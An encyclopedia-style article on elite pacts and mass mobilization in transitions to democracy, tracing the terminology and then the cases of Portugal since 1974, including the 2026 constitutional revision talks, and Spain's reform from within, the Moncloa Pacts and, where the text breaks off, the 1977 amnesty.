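# Elite pacts and mass mobilization in transitions to democracy

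## What a transition is, and the terms used to describe one

A transition to democracy is a country's passage from authoritarian rule to a system in which voters choose their government and can remove it. The modern series of transitions began in Portugal, where junior officers overthrew a dictatorship on 25 April 1974. By about 2012, countries in every region of the world had made more than seventy attempts, according to Schmitter's *Reflections on 'Transitology'*. Huntington's *How Countries Democratize* classifies most of the regimes they were leaving as one-party states, military governments or personal dictatorships.

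When such a regime ends, someone has to decide how votes turn into seats, whether the army answers to ministers, and whether courts may try the people who ran the old prisons. In some countries the outgoing rulers settled most of this themselves. In others a small group negotiated it in private, or an elected assembly decided it while strikers filled the streets. Political scientists study who writes the new rules and whether they last, and they have terms for distinguishing these cases.

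### The interval between two regimes

The usual definition comes from a 1986 book by Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who called a transition "the interval between one political regime and another". A regime here is the set of written and unwritten rules by which the main political actors deal with one another, so a new president under the old rules is not a transition. The interval begins when authoritarian rulers announce that they will significantly widen people's rights, and people believe them. It ends when some form of democracy, another authoritarian regime or a revolutionary government takes over. O'Donnell and Schmitter had good reason to leave the outcome open, because Schmitter had estimated that two of every three attempts at democracy in Latin America since 1900 had ended in a return to autocracy.

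Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, accepts the definition with one objection. O'Donnell and Schmitter held that the authoritarian rulers tend to control whatever effective rules exist during the interval. Mainwaring thinks this is true only at the beginning, because the rulers gradually lose the power to set rules alone. If he is right, a law from the first months is more likely than one from the second year to be the old regime's work.

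*Liberalization* is an easing of repression and a widening of civil liberties inside an authoritarian regime. *Democratization* is movement towards a different regime, one in which the rulers can lose office. Liberalization can happen without democratization. Several communist governments in Eastern Europe, for example, loosened their controls in the 1950s and 1960s, until the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968 ended this. Rulers who liberalize usually hope to stop there, or to hold elections that they expect to win. They often misjudge their position, and many mistake the silence they have imposed for support. When General Hugo Banzer of Bolivia set an election in motion in November 1977, he did not think he was beaten. In the early 1970s, General Alejandro Lanusse of Argentina ended up conceding nearly everything he had set out to prevent.

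### Pacts, ruptures and crowds

The *founding terms*, or settlement, are the rules and guarantees that political actors set during the transition. In Spain they included an electoral law, an amnesty in 1977 and a constitution in 1978.

A *pact* is an agreement among a limited set of actors who guarantee one another's vital interests and so limit open competition over them. Mohamedou and Sisk's *Reviving transitology* gives the example of South Africa, where the apartheid government could not suppress a mass movement with wide foreign support and gave up power through a series of negotiated pacts. A more inclusive constitutional assembly then drafted the new constitution. Scholars have long disputed whether pacts make democracy safer or merely narrower.

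In a *rupture* the old rulers lose power before they can negotiate the terms, as in Portugal in 1974. Pacts and ruptures differ in degree, and Spanish has a phrase for the mixture, *ruptura pactada*, a negotiated break. Mainwaring claimed that no recent authoritarian government had been defeated so completely that it lost all influence over what followed. The hardest case for his claim was Argentina, where the military government lost a war to Britain in 1982 and fell in disgrace. Even there the armed forces protected some of their interests, although this became clear only later.

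*Mass mobilization* is sustained collective action by large numbers of people, such as strikes and demonstrations, aimed at the regime. South Africa had it for years before its government began to negotiate, but Schmitter concluded that crowds tended to come out after a transition had begun, with exceptions such as the Philippines, South Korea and Czechoslovakia. His extreme case is Portugal, where no popular demonstration preceded the coup, but the coup set off the most extensive mobilization of all the cases. He adds that elites often opened the regime because they feared larger protests later. This makes the influence of crowds hard to measure, since a government may have acted out of fear of a protest that never took place.

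The *founding election* is the first competitive national election after authoritarian rule, such as Spain's in June 1977. The winner usually lost the next election or the one after, although O'Donnell and Schmitter had assumed it would govern for ten or twelve years, as had happened in several new democracies after the two world wars. O'Donnell named this pattern the Suárez curse, after Adolfo Suárez, the Spanish prime minister who won the first election and whose party later collapsed at the polls. A party that foresaw this would have reason to write rules it could accept when in opposition.

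An *authoritarian enclave* is a rule or office left by the old regime that limits elected governments. For example, Chile's 1980 constitution, written under General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, reserved senate seats for unelected members until a 2005 reform abolished those seats.

### The four kinds of actor

Divisions within both the regime and the opposition do much to explain how founding terms come about. In 1979 O'Donnell proposed a scheme for these divisions that most later writers have adapted. Inside the regime, *hard-liners* reject any opening, while *soft-liners* think the regime must gain some electoral legitimacy and are willing to talk to opponents to get it. In the opposition, *moderates* will accept guarantees for the old rulers, while *radicals*, whom O'Donnell called maximalists, will not. He also identified an opportunistic opposition of former regime supporters who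 changed sides late and cared little for democracy.

A pact needs soft-liners in the regime and moderates in the opposition who can negotiate with each other, and both must consider the more extreme members of their own side. Soft-liners strengthen their position by warning that hard-liners may stage a coup if the moderates reject their offer. Moderates can use the threat of the radicals in the same way. The threat has to be believable, but the negotiator must also be able to make his own side keep the agreement, and the more believable the threat is, the more doubtful that ability becomes.

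Soft-liners are seldom democrats; most of those who began an opening wanted a system in which they would keep power. A split in the regime need not concern democracy. In Argentina between 1969 and 1973, on Mainwaring's reading of O'Donnell, the regime's leaders may have opened politics mainly to limit their losses, after quarrels over other matters had weakened them and opponents had mobilized. People also move in and out of the soft-line position, so a government may have no convinced liberalizers when its troubles start and several a year later.

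### What scholars believed before 1974

Most American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s studied the social conditions of democracy and would have found this attention to bargaining odd. Seymour Martin Lipset, in *Political Man* (1960), compared national statistics and named affluence, urban life and education as requisites of democracy. Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, in *The Civic Culture* (1963), surveyed citizens in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Mexico and traced stable democracy to a particular mix of active and deferential attitudes. On this view, promoting growth and schooling abroad would promote democracy. According to *Prospects for Democracy*, a Wilson Center working paper, scholars later began to question the link between industrial growth and democracy because some of the more industrialized countries of South America had come under military rule.

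Dankwart Rustow, a political scientist, had already criticized the approach on other grounds. Rustow (1970), in *Transitions to Democracy*, distinguished two questions, what makes democracy possible and what makes it thrive, where others had asked only one. Rustow (1971), in *Sweden's Transition to Democracy*, argued that Lipset and the others studied democracies that already existed and so could say little about how a dictatorship becomes one. Their correlations also could not show which way the causes ran, since educated and prosperous citizens might make better democrats, or democratic governments might build more schools. Sweden fit the theory poorly. Around 1900 it ranked below the "stable dictatorships" in Lipset's recent Latin American figures on urbanization, telephones and secondary schooling, yet it was about to become a democracy. Its economy was growing by 26 per cent per head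 each decade, but Japan's was growing faster, at 34 per cent, and Japan did not democratize.

Rustow offered a sequence in place of preconditions. It requires only one background condition, national unity, meaning that people broadly agree on which country they belong to. First, social groups enter a long struggle that neither side can win. Next comes the decision, when leaders deliberately accept democratic rules as a compromise. The last stage is habituation, as politicians and voters grow used to the rules and come to believe in them. Nobody has to be a convinced democrat at the start. The compromise, he wrote, "will seem second best to all major parties involved", and a small circle of leaders is likely to play a disproportionate part in it.

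Sweden followed this sequence. In 1896 only about 6 per cent of Swedes had the vote, because the law tied it to income and property. Liberals and Social Democrats collected 364,000 signatures for a wider suffrage in 1899, and in 1902 as many as 116,000 workers joined a political strike. By then leading Conservatives had concluded that universal suffrage was inevitable, since Norway and Belgium had widened the vote and rising wages were carrying workers over the income threshold. They stopped trying to prevent it and sought "guarantees" against its effects. The Conservative Gustaf Axel Berg warned that if they delayed, they would get universal suffrage without guarantees. The compromise of 1907 gave men the vote for the lower chamber and gave Conservatives proportional representation, which allots seats according to each party's share of the vote. This denied the left the large majorities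 it might have won in single-member districts. By 1911 the electorate had doubled to 19 per cent of the population. Further reforms, which gave women the vote, followed after 1918, when the fall of the German empire had frightened the remaining opponents.

Rustow attributes the elite's decision to give way first to an organized attack on the old system, which carried at least an implied threat of violence, and second to the rulers' prudence. The elite did have a real choice, but his theory is not only about elite choice, as it is often described. Sweden was also a favourable case because it had old liberties of press and petition, and nobody disputed its borders. Schmitter later admitted, in discussing his own early work, that the identity of the country was the hardest question in Spain, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. There is no democratic way to settle that question, because someone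 must first decide who may vote on it.

### Why first rules might last

The 1907 guarantee of proportional representation did what its sponsors wanted. Rustow thought that single-member districts would very likely have given the Social Democrats a majority some time in the 1920s. Proportional representation instead encouraged a system of four or five parties, and by the time the Social Democrats governed in the 1930s, they had dropped their republicanism and pacifism. Rustow doubted that the electoral system made much difference in the long run, since competition for swing voters would probably have moderated the party anyway.

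The example suggests how a founding term can outlive the circumstances that produced it. People who receive seats, offices or immunity under a rule gain both a reason to defend it and the means to do so. A small party that owes its place in parliament to an electoral law is unlikely to vote to repeal it, and larger parties may need that party's votes. If amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, a minority of just over a third can protect whatever the constitution gave it.

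People in a transition choose quickly, with poor information about who supports them. Schmitter describes how their temporary arrangements pile up, set precedents and sometimes become part of the constitution. He calls the results "birth defects". He and Terry Karl argued that these defects differ with the type of transition. They distinguished reform, revolution, pact and imposition by whether elites or masses dominated and whether there was large-scale violence. The type of transition matters because it determines which actors are present afterwards and how strong they are.

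None of this guarantees that a rule will last. Those who benefit from it can lose strength or change their minds about what it does for them. A rule can also stay on paper while politicians bend it whenever they get the chance, a condition that Schmitter and Karl called unconsolidated democracy. Whether a founding term has lasted thus depends partly on whether people still obey it when doing so is against their interests.

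### Onset, survival and quality

Rustow's two questions have since become three, and running them together causes much confusion. The three are whether a dictatorship gives way to democracy (onset), whether the new democracy avoids breakdown (survival), and how well it protects rights and answers to its citizens (quality). Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, quote Rustow's remark that what keeps a democracy stable may not be what brought it into existence. Lipset's best-known sentence says that richer nations are more likely to "sustain" democracy, which is a claim about survival, but people have often taken it as one about onset.

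Conditions that help democracies survive do not necessarily make transitions more likely. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, a 1996 article, reported that a country's level of development did not predict transitions to democracy, and that poor dictatorships were as likely to become democracies as rich ones. On this account, wealthy countries are mostly democratic because wealthy democracies seldom fall. Other researchers have contested the finding, partly because it relies on classifying every country as either a democracy or a dictatorship.

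Many of the later transitions produced regimes between dictatorship and democracy. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016), following other scholars, calls these regimes competitive authoritarian because they hold elections that the opposition can contest, but on unfair terms. Two researchers may agree on every fact about such a country, yet one may count its transition as a success because the old dictator left, while the other counts it as a failure because the new one holds unfair elections.

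The role of politicians' beliefs also depends on whether one asks why rulers accept democracy or why it endures. Mainwaring objected to Rustow that democracy in Latin America had worked only where leaders wanted it for its own sake, citing Costa Rica, Venezuela and Colombia. Both could be right, because Rustow was answering the first question and Mainwaring's evidence concerned the second. Yet Venezuela has since lost its democracy under elected presidents, which suggests that one generation of leaders' commitment to democracy does not guarantee that the next will share it.

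Quality is the hardest of the three to judge. Schmitter was surprised that so few of the democracies he had studied collapsed. He thought one reason was that they had changed so little in property and economic power that the groups which had once backed dictatorship found their interests as safe as before. Leaving these groups' interests safe can therefore help a democracy survive, but it can also disappoint the people who struggled for it.

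## Portugal since 1974: a coup, mass mobilization and a revolutionary constitution

In 1975 Portugal's new rulers nationalized the banks, and farm labourers occupied the large estates of the south. Democracy still survived, and by the 1990s elected politicians had reversed most of the seizures.

In 1974 Portugal's dictatorship was nearly half a century old. António Salazar led it for most of that time, and Marcelo Caetano succeeded him in 1968. Since 1961 the regime had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. In the summer of 1973 the government also gave its career captains a professional grievance by issuing two decrees that let conscript officers enter the permanent corps on easy terms and overtake the captains in seniority. They began to meet in secret, and within months their group had become the Armed Forces Movement. By then they were complaining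 less about promotion than about the regime's refusal to end the war.

### From coup to revolution

On 25 April 1974 the Movement's units occupied the radio stations, the airport and the ministries in Lisbon. The Movement asked civilians by radio to stay at home, but thousands came out, put carnations in the soldiers' rifles and filled the square around the barracks where Caetano had taken refuge. He insisted on surrendering to a general, António de Spínola, so that power would not pass to the crowd.

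Spínola, who headed the ruling junta, wanted to keep in jail the political prisoners whom the old courts had convicted of violent crimes. Within two days of the coup, families and supporters gathered outside Caxias prison, near Lisbon, to demand the release of all the prisoners, and he gave way. Huge marches followed on 1 May, and then a wave of strikes. Workers and students held assemblies to expel managers and professors who had served the dictatorship, a process known as *saneamento* (cleansing). According to official reports, about 12,000 people had been removed or suspended by February 1975. Tenants took over empty housing, and workers took over factories whose owners had fled or threatened to close them. The police had lost their authority, and many soldiers would not act against the occupiers.

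Spínola twice tried to halt this, and each attempt sped it up. In September 1974 he called on a "silent majority" to demonstrate for him, but left-wing parties barricaded the roads into Lisbon, and he resigned the presidency. On 11 March 1975 officers loyal to him attempted a coup, which failed within hours. The Movement responded by creating the Council of the Revolution, a committee of officers with supreme power, which nationalized the banks and insurance companies within days. Bank employees had already occupied many of the branches. Because the banks owned shares in much of Portuguese industry, the state acquired a large part of the economy with them. In the Alentejo, the southern region of large estates, labourers went on to occupy more than a million hectares.

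The officers issued the decrees of March 1975, but strikers and occupiers had made it hard for them to do otherwise. The attempted coup from the right gave the officers an opportunity to act.

### Two pacts and an election

The Movement had promised in its programme to hold an election for a constituent assembly within a year. By early 1975 some of its members doubted that this was wise, and *O Movimento das Forças Armadas e a Assembleia Constituinte na Revolução Portuguesa* (Rezola, 2012) treats the holding of the vote as an open question at the time. The officers let it go ahead on conditions, which the main parties accepted on 11 April, two weeks before polling day, by signing a "platform of constitutional agreement" with the Movement. The Council of the Revolution would have to ratify the constitution the assembly wrote, and would judge whether later laws were constitutional. An assembly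 of the Movement's members would share sovereign powers with the elected parliament, and the two bodies would together choose the president.

The party leaders thus conceded much of the system of government before an election had shown how much support each of them had. They had little bargaining power, because the officers controlled all the armed force and could have cancelled the election.

Turnout in the Constituent Assembly election of 25 April 1975 was 91.7 per cent. Some officers had urged undecided citizens to hand in blank ballots, which would have suggested that the country was not ready for parties, but only about 7 per cent of ballots were blank or spoiled. The Socialists and the Popular Democrats, a centre-right party now called the Social Democratic Party (PSD), together won nearly two-thirds of the vote. The Communists, who had organized against the dictatorship for decades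 and were strong in the unions, won an eighth. The Socialists again came first and the Popular Democrats second in the parliamentary election a year later.

| Party | Vote, April 1975 | Seats (of 250) | Vote, April 1976 | Seats (of 263) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (PS) | 37.9% | 116 | 34.9% | 107 |
| Popular Democrats (PPD, later PSD) | 26.4% | 81 | 24.4% | 73 |
| Communist Party (PCP) | 12.5% | 30 | 14.4% | 40 |
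| Social Democratic Centre (CDS) | 7.6% | 16 | 16.0% | 42 |
| Portuguese Democratic Movement (MDP) | 4.1% | 5 | – | – |
| Popular Democratic Union (UDP) | 0.8% | 1 | 1.7% | 1 |

From then on two groups claimed the right to rule, one because it had made the revolution and the other because it had won the election. The Communist leader, Álvaro Cunhal, set out the revolutionaries' complaint in *A Constituição, consagração das vitórias da Revolução*, a 1976 text. He accused the Socialists, the Popular Democrats and the CDS, a conservative party, of breaking the pact they had signed by trying to turn the assembly into a rival to the government and the Council. He wrote that they had used the time before each day's business for violent attacks on the Movement. The facts are hardly in dispute, since the CDS leader did want the assembly to work as a parliament at once. The two sides disagreed over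 whether a promise the parties had made to armed men before the election still bound them after it.

The conflict peaked in November. Striking building workers besieged the assembly and kept the deputies inside overnight, but the decisive quarrel was over who commanded the troops in Lisbon. Their commander, Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, had planned the 1974 coup and sided with the far left. According to a chronology by the public broadcaster RTP, the president and senior officers discussed replacing him on 18 November, several Lisbon units declared their opposition the next day, and on 20 November the Council appointed Vasco Lourenço, a moderate, in his place. On 25 November paratroopers seized air bases. Units under António Ramalho Eanes, acting for the moderate officers, put down the revolt with little bloodshed. The Portuguese right remembers it as a failed communist coup, while many on the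 left deny that anyone had planned to take power. After the revolt, the far left lost its military support, and strikers and occupiers lost the protection that soldiers had given them.

The parties could now reopen the pact. In February 1976 the Movement negotiated a second version with five parties, which CD25A's *Document of the Month* (2026) lists as the Socialists, the Popular Democrats, the CDS, the Communists and the MDP. The new version dropped the Movement's assembly and had voters elect the president directly. But the Council of the Revolution kept its power to review laws and its control over legislation on the armed forces for a transitional period, which was to last through the first parliament.

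Portugal's transition was therefore a rupture that included pacts. *A Pacted Transition?* (2024), an article in *Historia y Política*, goes further and describes a "double transition" that lasted until 1982 and rested on five pacts: the two of 1975 and 1976, one to elect Eanes as president, one to re-elect him and one to revise the constitution. This corrects the view that the transition was pure upheaval, but the old regime took no part in any of the five pacts. The officers who obtained guarantees in 1975 and 1976 had overthrown the dictatorship, and they wanted to protect their revolution and their own place in the state.

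### What became of the 1976 constitution

The assembly approved the constitution on 2 April 1976, with only the CDS voting against. The constitution committed the republic to a "transition to socialism" and a classless society, and it made every nationalization since 25 April 1974 an "irreversible" conquest of the working classes. It also guaranteed rights to health care, housing and work. One article listed principles that no future revision could change, including proportional representation, the separation of church and state, the independence of the courts and collective ownership of the principal means of production. Any revision needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies and could not begin until the second parliament, in 1980.

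The Council of the Revolution was the first of the founding terms to be removed. When the waiting period ended, the governing centre-right coalition lacked the two-thirds of seats required to amend the constitution and needed the Socialists' votes. For six years, the Council's unelected officers had been able to strike down both sides' laws. The Council gave power only to soldiers, and its defenders in parliament were too weak to save it. In 1982 the coalition and the Socialists abolished it, gave its power of review to a new Constitutional Court and put the armed forces under the government.

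Nationalization lasted until 1989. Portugal had by then joined the European Community, and the PSD had a parliamentary majority but still needed Socialist votes to change the constitution. The two parties agreed on a revision that removed the word "irreversible" and the reference to a classless society, and the government began to sell off the banks and industries. The revision also deleted collective ownership from the list of principles that were meant to be beyond amendment. Jurists still dispute whether this was legitimate, because the list offers little protection if two-thirds of the deputies can shorten it. Parliament had begun reversing the land occupations earlier, returning estates to their owners from 1977.

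Parliament revised the constitution five more times between 1992 and 2005, often to fit European treaties. It kept proportional representation, the social rights, workers' committees and the Constitutional Court. It also kept the 1976 preamble, with its aim of opening the way to a socialist society, although governments no longer pursued that aim.

### The revision that parties are negotiating in 2026

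For fifty years nobody could change the constitution without the Socialists, but the election of May 2025 gave the three parties of the right enough seats to do so. A revision takes 154 votes out of 230. The centre-right alliance under Luís Montenegro won 91 seats, the far-right party Chega 60 and the free-market Liberal Initiative 9, for a total of 160, while the Socialists won 58. André Ventura, Chega's leader, called this a historic opportunity, according to Diário de Notícias' *Chega avança com revisão constitucional* (2026).

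Chega submitted its bill to revise the constitution on 7 May 2026. The party wants to alter 51 articles, allow life imprisonment and strip some naturalized citizens of their nationality. The bill would also remove the path to socialism from the preamble and abolish the limits on revision, according to ECO's *Chega quer prisão perpétua e perda da nacionalidade na Constituição* (2026). The PSD's deputies at first said they would vote the bill down because they would discuss a revision only in the second half of the parliamentary term, Pires (2026) reported in *PSD não vai a jogo e chumba as propostas de revisão constitucional*. At the end of May the speaker, José Pedro Aguiar-Branco, sent the bill to parliament's legal adviser instead of admitting it, mainly because it would repeal Article 288, which sets the limits on revision. The Socialists objected that he could only admit or reject it.

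ECO's *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional* (2026) reports that in June the PSD and Chega jointly asked to suspend the deadline for bills until 30 December. Montenegro nevertheless denied in July that he was negotiating with Chega. By late September he needed the Socialists to let his 2027 budget pass, and their condition was that a revision leave the limits alone. The PSD promised to respect the limits but still wanted a revision "without taboos", as Executive Digest's *PSD promete manter limites materiais da Constituição* (2026) reported. On 5 October the Socialist leader, José Luís Carneiro, announced that he had guarantees of a joint revision, according to dnoticias.pt's *PS exige ao Governo que deixe cair acordo com o Chega* (2026).

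Those guarantees bind Montenegro less than Carneiro suggested. Montenegro had said that he counted on the Socialists but excluded no one, according to Diário de Notícias' *Montenegro diz contar com PS na revisão constitucional mas sem excluir ninguém*. Carrapatoso (2026), in *O caminho (imprevisível) para a revisão constitucional*, pointed out that the PSD could still pass particular measures against the Socialists' will with the votes of Chega and the Liberals. But Montenegro's alliance and the Socialists together hold only 149 seats, five short of two-thirds, so even a revision agreed between the old partners needs votes from a smaller party. António José Seguro, a former Socialist leader who has been president since 2026, cannot refuse to sign a revision that parliament has passed.

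At the end of November, Chega added a right to a full pension at 65, or after 40 years of contributions, and claimed that the PSD had agreed to begin the revision in January 2027. Whether the 1976 limits survive thus again depends on an agreement among party leaders, this time in exchange for a budget.

### Fishman's comparison with Spain

Portugal and Spain left dictatorship within a few years of each other but in very different ways. Spain's reformers dismantled Franco's regime from within, under pressure from the opposition but with the state intact. The sociologist Robert Fishman has used the contrast to argue that a transition shapes a democracy's habits as well as its laws. His 2011 article *Democratic Practice after the Revolution* points to the partial overturning of social hierarchies in Portugal in 1974 and 1975, when employees judged their managers and labourers ran estates. His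 2019 book *Democratic Practice* develops the argument and focuses on what he calls the depth of democracy, the degree to which poor and disadvantaged people have a say.

Fishman claims that politicians in the two countries learned different unwritten rules. Portuguese politicians came to regard demonstrators as legitimate participants in politics whom they should talk to. Spanish politicians, who had negotiated in fear of a coup and had asked their own supporters for restraint, learned to keep decisions inside institutions and to regard protest as a danger. Later events entrenched both habits. In Spain, the moderate party that had led the transition collapsed in 1982, and a party well to its right took its place. In Portugal, the crucial change was the 1989 revision of the constitution. Social spending grew rapidly after it, and Fishman infers that the revolution's social commitments passed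 from state-owned firms to the welfare state.

According to Paris (2020), in a review of *Democratic Practice*, Fishman reports that protest movements influence policy more often in Portugal than in Spain and that journalists cover them more fairly. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, has grown more steadily in Portugal, where right-wing mayors have often kept it going, and in 2017 the government extended it to the whole country. Fishman also credits Portugal's democratic practice with lower unemployment. In the 1970s, Portuguese officials facing crowds in the streets took advice from left-wing American economists and gave priority to jobs, while Spanish officials gave priority to reducing inflation. The chapter *How Democratic Practice Matters* adds that Portugal made more progress in reducing poverty and in schooling.

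Fishman then tests his argument against two crises. During the euro crisis, Portugal and Spain both cut spending under similar outside constraints, but on his account Portugal's leaders kept listening to protesters and their cuts increased inequality less. Spain's leaders tried to discredit the protesters and created new penalties for some forms of protest. In Catalonia, he argues, the same refusal to treat opponents' demands as legitimate drove moderate Catalans towards independence.

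Paris accepts the core of this argument but doubts how widely it applies. Other researchers have confirmed that Portuguese politics is more open to protest than Spain's. On welfare, however, one comparison Paris cites found the two countries' systems far more alike than different, although it too traced Portugal's rapid catching-up partly to its transition. Portugal still has low wages and high income inequality by European standards, and Spain has brought women into parliament and ministries faster. Paris also cites Accornero and Pinto (2015), who found that the strikes and marches of the crisis years did little to reverse austerity. One exception came in September 2012, when the government dropped a rise in workers' social security contributions after hundreds of thousands of people marched against it.

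Some of the milder outcome may be due to the written constitution. In 2012 and 2013 the Constitutional Court struck down cuts to pensions and public employees' pay, which it could do whether or not politicians had inclusive habits. Fishman acknowledges the court's role but sees the main inheritance as cultural.

Because the comparison covers only two countries, any other difference between them could also be the cause. Spain, for instance, had a civil war to remember and strong regional nationalisms that Portugal lacks. Fishman dates the stable differences only from the 1990s, so party change, privatization and European membership could have produced them in the intervening fifteen years or so. He also argues, in *How Civil Society Matters in Democratization* (2013), that civil society and the path of a transition shape each other. If so, the crowds of 1974 were partly a product of the army's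 collapse, and their effect on what came later cannot be separated from that of the collapse.

One piece of Fishman's evidence is now weaker. He took the stability of Portugal's party system through the euro crisis as a sign that poorer citizens still felt heard. Chega was founded in 2019, the year his book appeared, and in 2025 it won 22.8 per cent of the vote and became the second-largest party in parliament.

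## Spain since 1976: reform from within, the 1977 amnesty and the 1978 constitution

Spain's dictatorship ended with a vote in its own parliament, two and a half years after Portugal's fell to a coup. General Francisco Franco, who had ruled since winning the civil war of 1936–39, died in November 1975. His chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, inherited most of his formal powers but much less of his authority. The king at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who planned a limited reform that would have kept the Communist Party illegal. That plan failed within months, and in July 1976 the king replaced Arias with Adolfo Suárez, the minister in charge of the Movimiento Nacional, the regime's only legal party.

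### Franco's parliament votes for its replacement

Few members of Franco's parliament, the Cortes, had ever won a competitive election. The regime had appointed some, and official unions, town councils and heads of families had chosen others under its supervision. In the autumn of 1976 Suárez asked the Cortes to pass the Law for Political Reform, a short bill that would replace it with two chambers elected by universal suffrage, apart from some senators whom the king would name. The new chambers would be able to change the constitutional order by absolute majority, subject to a referendum.

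Suárez followed Franco's procedure for changing a fundamental law, which required a two-thirds vote in the Cortes and then a referendum. The decree calling the referendum, published in the official gazette (BOE, 1976), cited Franco's Law of Succession. Officers and civil servants who had sworn to uphold Franco's laws could therefore accept the change without breaking their oath. In *Los pactos en las transiciones democráticas*, Soto Carmona (2017) calls this a "self-rupture" and quotes the jurist Pablo Lucas Verdú, who observed that the reformers violated the content of Franco's legal order by following its rules.

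On 18 November 1976 the Cortes passed the bill by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions. The journalist Lorenzo Contreras reported that nearly all the military members voted against, as did seven of the 34 former Franco ministers in the chamber.

Several things explain why so many members voted to abolish their own seats. They voted by roll call, and many owed their careers to the government. The speaker, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, who had drafted much of the bill, used a fast-track procedure. The right-wing group Alianza Popular (AP) gave its support after the government agreed to give rural provinces more weight in the new parliament. Suárez had also told senior generals in September that he could not legalize the Communist Party under its existing statutes. Many members could reasonably expect people like them to keep power, and after the first election, by Soto Carmona's figures, 34.5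 per cent of the governing party's deputies were independents from the Movimiento.

The opposition wanted a provisional government and a clean break, and asked voters to abstain in the referendum of 15 December. Turnout was 77.7 per cent, and 97.4 per cent of valid votes were in favour. Opposition leaders then began to negotiate with Suárez over the conditions for an election.

The hardest condition was legalizing the Communists, who had the largest clandestine organization in the country. On 24 January 1977 far-right gunmen killed four labour lawyers and an employee in their office on Atocha street in Madrid. Communist stewards kept the huge funeral crowd silent and orderly, which made it easier for Suárez to argue that the party would not threaten public order. He met its leader, Santiago Carrillo, in secret in February and legalized the party on 9 April, during the Easter holiday. Carrillo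 accepted the monarchy and its flag within days. The navy minister resigned, and according to Soto Carmona there was a real danger of a coup from the time of the legalization.

In the founding election of 15 June 1977, Suárez's Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD) won 34 per cent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats in Congress, the lower house. The Socialists won 29 per cent, the Communists 9 and AP 8. Suárez could govern, but he did not have the majority he needed to write a constitution on his own.

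### Pressure from below or bargaining above

Many accounts of the transition centre on the king, Suárez and Fernández-Miranda, who chose how to carry out the reform and kept the state intact. Others start with the strikes. The Labour Ministry counted under 2 million working days lost to strikes in 1975, about 12.6 million in 1976 and about 16.6 million in 1977. Some 2.5 million workers took part in 1976 and nearly 3 million in 1977. Other counts differ, partly because most strikes were illegal until a decree of March 1977. Strikers usually wanted higher wages, but many also demanded an amnesty and free unions. On 3 March 1976 police in the Basque city of Vitoria fired on strikers leaving a church and killed five people.

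Soto Carmona divides the process at the June 1977 election. Before it, he argues, civil society drove the transition, and politicians, who often lagged behind public opinion, had to adapt. Afterwards the parties had representatives with a mandate, and agreements among elites replaced popular pressure. Spaniards remembered the civil war and feared the army, and in his account they moderated the conflict themselves and pushed aside politicians who insisted on either continuity or a complete break with the dictatorship.

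The events of 1976 support a narrower version of this. The strikes of that winter and spring helped to make Arias's plan unworkable, since he could neither satisfy the strikers nor suppress them without intolerable consequences. But the opposition could not impose its own plan, and Suárez and his allies decided what would replace Arias's. A general strike on 12 November, six days before the vote in the Cortes, did not stop the bill, and the opposition's call to abstain in the referendum failed.

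Strikes did not decline when the pacts began, so the division at June 1977 is too neat in one respect. Spain lost about 19 million working days to strikes in 1979, more than in either 1976 or 1977. But party leaders could now negotiate on the strikers' behalf.

### The Moncloa Pacts

The new government's most urgent problem was the economy. According to *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (2011), a study of the negotiations, the election gave Suárez the legitimacy to act on a four-year-old crisis, but the depth of the crisis and his lack of a majority forced him to seek agreement. His deputy prime minister for the economy, Enrique Fuentes Quintana, drafted a programme that the cabinet approved on 6 October 1977. The parties received it two days later at the first meeting in the Moncloa palace, the prime minister's residence, according to El País' *Resumen del programa económico aprobado en la Moncloa*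 (1977).

On 25 October Suárez signed the economic agreement with the leaders of all the parliamentary groups, including Carrillo, the Socialist Felipe González and AP's Manuel Fraga, a former Franco minister. Fraga refused to sign a second agreement, on civil liberties. Congress endorsed the economic text on 27 October, and the Senate endorsed both agreements on 11 November.

The economic agreement rested on a wage ceiling. The official text, Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Los Pactos de la Moncloa*, assumed inflation of about 30 per cent for 1977, though the price index ended the year 26.4 per cent higher. For 1978 the signatories set a target of 22 per cent for average price rises and limited the growth of each firm's wage bill to 20 per cent, or 22 per cent with seniority and promotions. Firms that paid more would lose state credit and tax relief, and could dismiss up to 5 per cent of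 their staff if union demands had caused the excess. Workers would previously have expected a rise that made up for past inflation, but the ceiling followed the government's forecast. If prices rose faster than forecast, workers would bear the loss unless the review planned for June 1978 corrected it.

The left obtained much in return, at least on paper. The signatories promised a progressive income tax, a permanent wealth tax and 700,000 new school places during 1978. They also promised to raise total spending on pensions by 30 per cent that year and to increase the state's share of social security funding from 3.5 per cent in 1977 to 20 per cent in 1983. Unions would gain seats on the bodies that supervised social security. The political agreement covered press freedom, the right of assembly, the decriminalization of adultery and contraception, and the trial of police officers in ordinary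 courts. The Madrid daily Ya judged that the parties had added a great deal to the government's draft, especially on social security, education and housing.

The government carried out the core of the economic programme. Inflation fell to 16.5 per cent by the end of 1978, and workers whose pay rose by the permitted amount did not lose purchasing power that year. Parliament passed the new income tax in September 1978. Soto Carmona credits the pacts with laying the foundations of the Spanish welfare state, because spending on pensions, health, education and unemployment benefit grew in the following years. A promised statute for state-owned companies never became law. Unemployment rose from under 6 per cent in 1977 to more than 16 per cent in 1982.

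No union signed the pacts. Spain had not yet held the 1978 union elections that would show whom each union represented, so the Socialist and Communist parties negotiated in place of the unions close to them. Comisiones Obreras, the Communist-led union, backed the pacts, while the Socialist UGT at first opposed them. But in 1979 and 1980 the employers made their agreements on wages and labour relations with the UGT and left Comisiones out. Soto Carmona concludes that the pacts brought real advances but caused unions and other social organizations to lose public support.

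### The amnesty of October 1977

Amnesty had been a central demand of the opposition. Demonstrators in Barcelona in February 1976 marched for "liberty, amnesty and a statute of autonomy". Suárez issued a partial amnesty in July 1976, which left out people convicted of violent crimes. Basque protesters campaigned for the release of prisoners through the spring of 1977.

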